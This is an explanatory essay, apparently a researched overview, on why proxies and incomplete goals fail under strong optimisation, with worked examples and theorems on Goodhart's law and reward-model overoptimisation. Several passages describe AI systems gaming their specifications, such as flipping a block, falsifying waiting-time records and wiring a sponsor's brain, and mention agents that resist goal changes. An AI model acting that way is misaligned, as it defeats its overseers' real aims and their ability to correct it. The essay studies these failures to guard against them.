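# Why complete goal specification is hard for a superintelligent planner with many options

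## What does it mean to give a planner a complete goal?

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that generates possible courses of action, predicts their results, scores those results and selects the course with the best score. Route-finding software does this with roads, and a chess program does it with moves. The people who use a planner supply the scoring standard, and complete goal specification is the problem of making that standard good enough that they can accept whichever plan scores best.

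Giving a route finder a complete goal is seldom hard, since nearly everything it can propose is an ordinary drive between two points. It becomes hard when a planner can choose among many kinds of action, so writers on AI safety have studied the problem mostly with superintelligence in mind. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a superintelligent system as one that is "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

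### The planning loop

*AGI safety course workbook*, teaching material by Shah and Krakovna from Google DeepMind, presents the planning loop as a short program. For every possible plan, the program predicts the consequences of carrying it out and scores them with a metric. It then executes the plan whose consequences scored highest. No real machine can go through every possible plan, so a working planner generates a limited set of candidates, often by varying the ones that have scored well so far. The other steps stay the same.

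The option space is the set of all plans a planner could find and carry out, including those its users would not think of. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) points out that a superintelligent machine would be useful because it could find shortcuts its programmers never considered, and that the same ability could lead to harm they never considered. In a small real case described by Bird and Layzell (2002), a genetic algorithm (a search method that breeds and mutates candidate designs) had to make an oscillator. As Soares and Fallenstein retell it, the algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. That option would not have existed in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant to the problem.

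A planner's criteria are the features of an outcome or a plan that count towards its score. People rarely give a planner criteria that cover everything they care about. The criteria they do give it are called a proxy. In a toy example from Shah and Krakovna, the goal is to push one box into a hole, but the robot's metric adds a point for each box. A side effect is a change that a plan causes but that is not part of its goal. Side effects can be harmless, but the ones that matter here are mostly unwanted.

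### A shorter wait for surgery

Suppose a city's hospital board asks a planner to shorten the average wait for surgery. To keep the arithmetic small, let the city have ten patients. Eight need routine operations and wait 10 weeks each. Two are very ill, need a specialist team and an intensive-care bed, and wait 40 weeks each. The average is (8 × 10 + 2 × 40) / 10 = 16 weeks. The planner searches and finds five plans that do better (the figures are invented):

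| Plan | Wait of the eight routine patients | Wait of the two very ill patients | Score: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10 weeks | 40 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Hire more surgeons | 6 weeks | 26 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Pool the waiting lists of all hospitals | 7 weeks | 22 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Turn away the two very ill patients | 10 weeks | no operation | 10 weeks |
| Give their theatre time to routine cases | 1 week | 46 weeks | 10 weeks |
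| Start the clock six weeks later | 10 weeks, 4 on record | 40 weeks, 34 on record | 10 weeks |

The board had in mind plans like hiring surgeons and pooling the lists. Turning the sickest patients away also brings the average down, because it covers only people who get an operation, and the eight who remain wait 80 weeks in total. Moving theatre time leaves a total of 100 weeks of waiting, 92 of them for two patients. Starting the clock later shortens only the recorded waits. All five plans score 10 weeks, so a planner that ranks by that number has no reason to prefer one. If the board adds cost as a second criterion, as most boards would, the planner will probably choose a plan the board didn't want, since a new rule about the clock is cheaper than a new surgeon.

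The planner may predict in full detail that two people will go untreated and die, but this prediction doesn't affect its choice because the scoring step counts only the average wait. A more modest goal doesn't help either. If the board asks for an average of ten weeks and no further improvement, all five plans meet the target. A smaller option space would help. If the planner could decide only how many surgeons to hire, the average wait would be a serviceable criterion.

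A complete specification is a set of criteria under which the best-scoring plan is acceptable to the people who set the goal, whatever plans are available. The final clause makes this a strong condition. Imagine that only two plans are available, one acceptable and one not. The acceptable plan then has to score higher, and the same goes for every such pair. So completeness comes down to this: S(a) > S(b) for every acceptable plan a and every unacceptable plan b, where S is the score. (This takes for granted that the board's view of what is acceptable does not shift with the alternatives, and that at least one acceptable plan exists, if only the plan of changing nothing.)

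A complete specification can rank the acceptable plans in any order. Board members may disagree about whether hiring new surgeons is better than pooling lists, and the specification need not settle that. But it must rank both plans above every plan that turns patients away or falsifies records, and above every other bad plan, including those no one has thought of.

### Writing the criteria and checking the plan

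Good criteria are half of what the board needs. It also has to know, before anyone acts, that the plan in front of it is a good one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Fallenstein also worked, put the two halves into a single definition. It concerns a "Task AGI", an artificial general intelligence that carries out limited orders from people. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Safe plan identification and verification*, asks how users can convey a task, through training cases, answered queries and abstract instructions, so that

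- (a) the AI can identify outcomes in which the task was fulfilled,
- (b) it can generate an okay plan for reaching some such outcome without bad side effects, and
- (c) the user can verify, by further questions, that the plan actually is okay.

In the surgery case, (a) fails if the planner counts starting the clock later as shortening the wait, and (b) fails if it turns patients away. For (c), someone on the board has to ask who will go without an operation under this plan and be able to rely on the answer.

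The definition requires much less than a full account of human values. Yudkowsky includes only "as much value identification as is needed" to give some idea of which outcomes the user would think okay. He leaves out corrigibility (whether an AI lets people correct it) and the job of building the AI. A surgery planner has to be right about consent, honest records and the treatment of the very ill, but it doesn't need a theory of the good life.

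*Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, the wiki where Yudkowsky worked out many of these ideas, contrasts a task-directed AGI with a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own authority. It suggests that specifying "cure cancer" adequately, with no dead patients or other side effects, might be simpler than specifying everything of value, but describes the improvement as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In the page's comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the task would be much easier. He thought an instruction such as "do no harm" would probably have to rely on predicting what the user would call a harm, and that a system able to predict this well would already have solved most of the problem. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could avoid needless effects of any kind and report the large ones for checking, without a fine-grained theory of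 which effects are harms. He thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign would be much harder to build.

The surgery example suggests that how much a goal can leave out depends on the planner's options. When the planner can only move operations between theatres, few values are relevant, and most of them are medical. If it can also close schools to pay for surgeons, the goal needs to account for the value of schooling too.

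### Wiener and Bostrom

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote about machines that score options and select among them before the current vocabulary existed. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes game-playing programs that gave numerical weights to pieces gained or lost and to their mobility, then chose the play with the greatest weight. Better programs adjusted the weights using the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat their programmer at checkers.

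His worry was about the same method away from the board. A machine for conducting nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine could well win on points and lose the country. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he found out that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also drew on W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for the death of his son. (Yudkowsky later wrote a fable of his own in this line, about a wishing machine called the Outcome Pump.)

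Wiener wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The condition about interference is easy to leave out when quoting the line. He thought that human criticism of a fast machine might come too late to be useful, because people might not understand how it worked until well after it had finished its task. The bottle factory has both problems, since its criterion leaves out whether anybody is buying bottles and the owner learns of this half a year late.

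In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. To write that goal down, the programmer needs a utility function, a rule that gives each possible world a number based on how much happiness it contains. "Computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives," Bostrom writes, so the programmer must define the word, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

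Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes Bostrom as saying that coding a complete representation of human goals by hand appears "hopelessly out of reach", and adds that even simple goals are just as hard to specify completely. "Maximize paperclips" doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or would break on first use. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a machine that maximizes paperclips has a reason to keep some paper and some people in existence, and Petersen considers such a machine considerably less threatening.

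Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an outcome that satisfies the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose. An excerpt from his book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, and its performance improves as its abilities grow. Then it becomes capable enough to find that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. The goal stayed the same throughout, but years of good behaviour were evidence only about the plans available to the AI at the time.

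Bostrom's programmer had to work in code. A hospital board can now type its request in plain English to a system that handles words like "happiness" and "patient" fairly well, so nobody has to define them in terms of memory registers. But the request still mentions only waiting times. Some systems might fill in the rest as the board would, and others might not, which raises several questions that are easy to confuse.

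### Right criteria, adopted criteria, and knowing which you have

One question is whether the criteria are right, another is whether the AI adopts them, and a third is whether anyone can tell.

A superintelligence would probably know what its makers meant, as people often point out, but Soares replies that understanding an intention does not compel a system to act on it. He compares this to humans, who have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives. In the planning loop, understanding is part of the prediction step. A planner with an excellent model of the board can predict that the board will be horrified by a plan, but this won't affect its choice unless the plan's score depends on the board's reaction. Stating a goal, even perfectly, is therefore a separate task from getting an AI to adopt it.

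Shah and Krakovna make a similar distinction for trained systems. In specification gaming, the training data is incorrect, and the system competently pursues what the data rewarded. In one of their quiz examples, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. In goal misgeneralization, the training data is correct, but the system competently pursues some other goal anyway. Even with better-stated criteria, the surgery planner would do this if the board had approved only good plans in training, but those plans all happened to shorten the list of names and the planner had learned to shorten the list.

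Soares warns that it is hard to write a formal goal whose best solution is one people would value, and hard to confirm that anyone has done so. A board can face either difficulty without the other. A board with bad criteria but a reliable check loses some time, because it sees that the plan turns patients away, rejects it and rewrites the request. If the criteria are good and the planner has adopted them, a board with no means of checking is safe, but it has no more reason for confidence than a board whose planner is about to change the clock. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) treat specifying the right objective as one of two major obstacles. The other is designing systems that avoid unintended consequences even when the objective does not quite match what the designers intended. Some writers would go further and build only "tool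 AI", which hands its plans to people for approval and never acts on them itself. Safety would then depend almost entirely on how well people can check the plans.

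## What happens to the things a goal leaves out?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Edge.org, that a system optimising a function of several variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, who got exactly what they asked for.

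A planner may push a variable that its score leaves out to an extreme, rather than ignore it, because doing so frees resources for something the score includes. The surgery planner gains nothing from closing a school in itself, but it can use the school's budget to pay for surgeons. Each transfer shortens the average wait a little, and because the criteria don't mention schooling, the harm to schooling never counts against a transfer. The planner stops only when the school budget is empty or when more surgeons would no longer help. Russell's "often" is a fair qualification, since not every omitted variable is affected. The colour of the school gates is also missing from the score, but it will probably stay the same because repainting them would free no resources for surgery.

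### Attributes, a constraint and a proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model to find out when an incomplete goal does harm. It has four ingredients:

- The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Higher is better, and attribute i cannot fall below a lower bound bᵢ.
- People's utility U depends on all L attributes and goes up whenever any one of them goes up.
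- A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The constraint function C also goes up with every attribute, so having more of anything takes up some of the available room.
- The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and goes up with each of those. The rest are the unmentioned attributes.

A robot, meaning any AI agent, changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states. In the long run it raises the proxy to its highest feasible value, or without limit if there is no highest value. People know nothing else about how the robot behaves. The model covers only proxies that omit attributes, not those that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly.

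### A recommender in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to the users of a website. Its designer cares about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is the sum A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Because ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, the designer gives the system the proxy A + B.

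The paper plots how utility rises and then falls. To follow it with figures, suppose that the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue and plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below 0. (The starting point and the bound are chosen for this illustration.) Suppose also that the system raises A and B in step and lowers C and D in step:

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy: A + B | Utility: A + B + C + D |
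|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

All five states use up the whole allowance of 100, so every gain in A or B requires a loss in C or D. With the total of the squares fixed, a small increase in A reduces C by A/C times as much. At the start this ratio is one seventh, so revenue can rise with little loss of diversity. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the ratio is one, and utility reaches its maximum of 20. By (7, 7, 1, 1) the ratio is seven, but the system keeps trading diversity for revenue because the proxy doesn't count diversity. Its last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers utility by 1.86.

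With this starting point, any pair of attributes used as the proxy leads to a final utility of 14.1, so the choice of A and B did not cause the poor result. A designer who had picked diversity and well-being would have done worse along the way, with utility falling from the first step, because the site already had plenty of both.

### Why unmentioned attributes hit the bottom

The paper's first theorem covers every case of this kind. If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

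To prove this, suppose the world has settled at a state where some unmentioned attribute, say diversity, is still above its lower bound. Because C increases with every attribute, lowering diversity slightly reduces C, which leaves room to raise a mentioned attribute, say ad revenue, a little. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, since the proxy includes revenue but not diversity. So the old state did not have the highest proxy score, and a robot that optimises completely would not have settled there.

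The argument depends only on the fact that diversity takes up room and the proxy omits it, not on how much people value diversity. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that anything bad has happened. An attribute's lowest possible value might be quite tolerable, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not even be suboptimal.

### When the loss has no limit

Their second theorem deals with how bad the final state can be. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 and have a utility of at least u is compact, which roughly means that the set has edges in all directions and includes them. Someone who keeps changing the world in any one direction therefore eventually reaches a state that is, in the paper's words, "infeasible or undesirable".

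Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising an incomplete proxy can make utility arbitrarily low. When it holds, for any level of utility and any proxy that omits at least one attribute, fully optimising the proxy brings utility to that level or below if the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

Compactness leads to this result because it guarantees that, among all feasible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an unmentioned attribute slightly further, if the bound allows it, and use the freed room to raise a mentioned one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least u. A robot that maximizes the proxy therefore ends in a state with utility below u, whatever route or algorithm it used.

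The recommender example cannot show an unlimited loss, because the square of a negative attribute is positive and so takes up room instead of freeing it. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth (2026), gives an example in which the loss can grow without limit. Utility is the sum of two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. With both lower bounds at 0, the robot ends with x at about 4.25 and no beauty, for a utility of 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would lower it that far to gain less than 0.1 in happiness, and utility would end at about −5.7. With a bound of −100, utility would end near −96.

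Compactness arises most naturally from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility that a little more of the attribute adds, divided by the extra room it takes up. Compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and increasing an attribute always takes up at least some minimum of extra room.

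Neth also gives a case where the condition fails and the proxy does no harm. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The robot gives up one unit of x for each unit of y. A unit of y is always worth twice as much to people as a unit of x, so every trade raises utility even though the proxy omits x.

### Freezing the rest, or changing the proxy

The paper also has two positive results. Both keep the compactness condition and further assume that utility is concave (marginal returns don't increase), the constraint is convex (marginal costs don't decrease), and both functions are smooth.

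One remedy is to let the robot's instructions refer to the full state, so that they can require it to keep every unmentioned attribute at its present value while it optimises the mentioned ones. People set the proxy equal to their own utility with those present values filled in. The proxy then equals their utility in every state the robot can reach, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Impact measures, which penalise a plan for how much it changes the world, are attempts to approximate this remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult because the robot must avoid affecting a set of attributes that is presumably large and unknown.

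The remedy can also be safe but useless. In the recommender, freezing diversity and well-being at 7 limits the sum of the squares of A and B to 2. The best the system can then do is A = B = 1, which is where it started.

The other remedy is for people to check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. This does not help in the worst case. A robot might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, because that gain counts as progress on the proxy. The only safe move is to switch such a robot off before it acts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up an attribute the proxy omits only to make room for one it includes.

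If the robot is efficient, the right proxy consists of the J attributes that are currently most sensitive. Near the present state, any increase in this proxy provably also increases utility. In the recommender, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the designer's original proxy was exactly right. It remains right until the state reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities equal 1/10 and the system should be switched off. People can do this in time only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for how often they check, and doesn't interfere with their attempts to change its goal.

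The two remedies work better together than either does alone. People put the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, freeze the others, and update the choice as the robot acts. Utility then provably converges to the best feasible value. In the recommender example, people could first choose revenue and diversity, freezing engagement at 1 and well-being at 7. The system evens out revenue and diversity at 5 each, which raises utility from 16 to 18. People then choose engagement and well-being, and evening those out raises utility to 20.

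Neth objects that these remedies require the very measurements that people lacked when they resorted to a proxy. To know which attributes are most and least sensitive, the designer has to measure all of them and know how much each one adds to utility. A designer who could do that for community well-being would have had little reason to leave it out of the goal. I think this objection is right about the optimal scheme, which needs exact sensitivities at every step, but weaker against occasional correction by people with a rough sense of what is getting scarce.

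### Do attributes always compete?

Theorem 1 assumes that every attribute uses up some of a shared budget, but in practice some do not. If revenue and well-being drew on separate budgets, the recommender could raise revenue without reducing well-being. Some attributes even support each other. Miserable users may leave the site and take their ad revenue with them, so a system that optimises revenue may also protect their well-being. Petersen's paperclip machine, which keeps some people in existence so that its clips have a use, benefits people in the same way. But a system protects these attributes only as far as doing so serves its proxy. Keeping users on the site may take much less well-being than they would want.

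Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume nothing connects the robot to people's utility except the proxy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) relaxes this assumption. In its model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among N qualities of its work, and evaluators score only K of them. Suppose a quality is worth w to people and the evaluation rewards it with weight r. The agent gives it weight λr + (1 − λ)w if evaluators score it and only (1 − λ)w if they don't. Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than people's real goals, drives the agent's behaviour.

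Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above zero, unscored qualities get less effort than would be best, unless the best amount is already zero, in which case they get none. In 1991, the economists Holmström and Milgrom reached a similar result for agents who shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones.

How much this matters depends on λ. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable but only one is scored, w and r both equal 1, and results grow as the square root of effort. The best split of effort is 50–50. At λ = 0.5 the agent splits its effort 80–20, and people lose about 5 per cent of the possible value. At λ = 0.9 the split is 99–1 and the loss is about 23 per cent. Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but in their model a smaller λ makes the loss smaller. An agent that partly shares people's goals still puts some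 effort into the unscored quality, though too little.

### Neth's criticism of compactness

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition to add to it. In one respect, it is too weak. If the example of happiness and beauty starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, compactness holds but the robot ends at 4.25, leaving people slightly better off. They gain because beauty cannot fall below 0, and also because the starting state left more than half of the room unused. The second theorem describes what would happen if lower bounds were low enough, which they may not be.

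In another respect, compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a floor. Neth passes the sum x + y through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps all numbers to values between 0 and 1 without changing their order. Compactness no longer holds, but people still rank all the states as before, and the robot still moves to the same corner, which they consider worse than a balanced state. So a proxy can evidently cause harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

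Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest feasible utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound. The robot then misses the best outcome, because it drives every unmentioned attribute to its lower bound. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than today's. The robot then leaves the world worse than it started. Neth finds this plausible for a world that is at least somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department that maximizes its publication count might be better off with more papers that are slightly less significant, but if their significance falls to the minimum, no number of papers makes up for it.

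Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommender at (1, 1, 7, 7) does not satisfy it, because a state with no diversity and about 5.8 of everything else has a utility of 17.3, which is higher than the starting utility of 16. The proxy A + B still lowers utility to 14.1, because it drives down both diversity and well-being. If the designer added well-being to the proxy, the system would end in the state with no diversity and a utility of 17.3. Omitting diversity would then keep people from the best outcome but still leave them better off than at the start, by their own measure.

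### Does the optimisation have to run to the end?

These theorems all describe where the robot ends up. As Neth notes, they imply nothing about how fast it gets there without further assumptions about its path. In the recommender example, utility stays above its starting value until the proxy reaches 14, which is 99 per cent of its maximum. In the example of happiness and beauty, a robot that starts at (3, 3) and first uses up the spare room leaves people no worse off until it reaches (4, 2), at 94 per cent of the proxy's maximum. A planner that stops well short of the maximum could therefore be useful in both examples, but these percentages depend on the shape of the constraint, and a badly chosen proxy can do harm at once.

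Limited capability might prevent this. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, say it is unclear whether people could easily avoid scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. They give their own conditions under which a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective. Marklund and colleagues prove that the right limit on capability, between these extremes, prevents catastrophe and also produces valuable results. The recommender's curve also has its best point in the middle.

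A planner may also keep working on a seemingly modest goal after it looks finished. In a talk, the executive director of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the example of the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in the film *Fantasia*. If the broom works to raise the probability that the cauldron is full, it can still use any spare resources to raise that probability slightly when it is already 99.9 per cent. It might add another bucket of water in case the cauldron has a leak.

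Neth describes a method called "chill optimization", in which people let a system pursue the best proxy they can think of, switch it off when things start to get worse, and try again with a better proxy. They only need to know whether life is improving overall, so they don't have to measure every attribute. Neth considers this plausible for public policy and for AI, with some reservations. The system has to let people switch it off. Other events may be causing the decline or hiding it. The effects of the proxy may also arrive late, as they did for Wiener's bottle manufacturer, who could have stopped his factory at any time but would still have been six months too late.

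## Why do stronger search and more options make small errors matter more?

Unlike the recommender's proxy, which left out whole attributes, a score can cover everything people care about and still be slightly wrong about each plan, rating some too high and others too low. If someone picked plans at random, these errors would cancel out on average. But a planner picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because it has a large error in its favour.

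### The best of a hundred plans and the best of a million

Suppose each plan's score S is its true value V plus an error X, where V and X are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 100 plans is about 3.5. With a million plans, the largest draw is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score is about 6.9.

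On average, half of the winning score is error. A score of 6.9 might come from a value of 5 and an error of 1.9, or from a value of 1.9 and an error of 5. Because value and error have the same distribution, any split is as likely as its reverse, so value and error each average half the score.

| Plans searched | Score of the winner | True value of the winner | True value of the best plan available |
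|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The errors across all million plans still average zero, but the winning plan's error is about 3.4, so its score is about twice its true value. The winning plan also falls further short of the best one as the search grows, by 0.7 with 100 plans and by 1.4 with a million. Even so, the winning plan's true value rises in every row, so people with a planner like this should want it to search all million plans.

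In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that true value keeps growing in proportion to the score when value and error are normally distributed and value varies more than error, even if the two are correlated. The example above, where they vary equally, behaves the same way. They call this case "benign", although the score becomes less informative among higher-scoring plans. In the example, the correlation between score and value is 0.71 across all plans but only about 0.2 among plans that score above 6.9, so the score is good for telling good plans from bad ones but little help in choosing among the top plans.

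### When very large errors are common

Whether true value keeps rising depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. The normal distribution has a light tail.

Suppose that half of all plans are good, with a value of +1, and the other half are bad, with a value of −1. Each plan's score is its value plus an error. The errors follow a power law, so the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x of at least 1. A plan that scores 5, higher than about 99 per cent of plans, is either good with an error of 4 or bad with an error of 6. Errors near 4 are about five times as common as errors near 6, so about 84 per cent of the plans with this score are good.

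About one plan in a million scores above 100. A plan that scores exactly 100 has an error of 99 if it is good and 101 if it is bad. These errors are almost equally common, so the plan has a 52 per cent chance of being good, little better than a coin toss. If the errors were normally distributed, an error of 99 would be vastly more likely than one of 101, and the plan would almost certainly be good.

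Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the case where a plan's score is its true value plus an error. They assume that value and error are independent, that the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than usual), and that value has a sufficiently lighter tail. They prove that as the planner demands higher scores, the average true value of the plans that qualify approaches the average for all plans. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average true value of qualifying plans instead rises without limit.

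"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first result, since true value falls only to its starting point. If the average plan is harmless, the only loss is the effort spent searching.

Kwa and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on human judgements and then train a language model to write text that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the language model's original behaviour, because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text. Heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. Suppose a model behaves as it did before except in one reply in 10,000, where it produces text that scores a million points too high. This raises its average score by 100 without making its replies any better. If the errors have a heavy enough tail, such replies were not especially rare to begin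 with, so the penalty for making them slightly more common is tiny.

The evidence on whether real errors are heavy-tailed is limited but fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, one small and one medium-sized, on 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked roughly normally distributed, though one set of plots was ambiguous. A deliberate search for text with very high scores also found only modest ones, but it could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

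### Errors that depend on value

The reassuring theorem also assumes that value and error are independent, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption. They suspect this violation explains why earlier experiments found that true performance fell under heavy optimisation even though the scores had light tails.

They give an example in which value is normal and the score is exactly right for every plan whose value is below −1 or above 1. For plans in between, the score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of value, so the score is unbiased, and none of them has a heavy tail. Yet nearly all of the very high scores belong to plans from the middle band, because an outstanding plan gets only the score it deserves. However long the planner searches, true value levels off. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the densities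 put it at 1, the top of the band.)

True value can also fall below its starting point. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case in which plans have an average value of 1 and a minimum of 0, and low-value plans tend to have larger errors. With one choice of the paper's parameters, about one plan in 400 scores above 20, and those plans have an average value of only about 1/400, far worse than plans picked at random. They call this "strong" Goodhart. In this family of cases, a lighter tail makes true value fall faster, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how bad the result will be.

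The errors in the surgery plans' scores are dependent in this way. Turning away the two very ill patients raises the plan's score by removing their long waits from the average, but turning them away also makes it a terrible plan. Assuming that errors are independent would suit a hospital board with noisy data on waiting times much better than one whose criterion gives higher scores to plans that neglect patients.

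### Goodhart's law

"Goodhart" in these results refers to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

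Regressional Goodhart comes from an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal, as in the table of winning scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, because a planner can use Bayes' rule to correct for expected error. Suppose values have a standard deviation of 1, as before. One plan scores 6 by a method whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, and another scores 5 by a method whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The first plan's expected true value is 1.2 and the second's is 4, so the planner should take the second plan despite its lower score, but it must know how large each method's errors usually are to work this out.

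In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were related. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Past cases show how far the proxy tends to differ from the goal within the familiar range, but the relationship may change abruptly outside it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to favour length, and selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered the models in their study too weak to do this, but warned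 that the trends they measured might break down once models could.

### One wrong configuration in a million

The results so far concern typical plans with random errors, while *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines worst cases. In its setup, researchers can guarantee that an agent's value function, the rule by which it scores states of the world, passes some test of closeness to human values. They then let the agent optimise the world, and the paper works out which tests would rule out a disaster.

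Its definition of an optimiser covers many kinds of search. An optimiser takes a value function that scores each state of the world, a starting probability for each state, and a number k, the optimisation power, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same, and as k rises the average score never falls. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states whose scores are close to the maximum, and the average score approaches the maximum too. The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. An agent that jumps straight to the best state also fits the definition.

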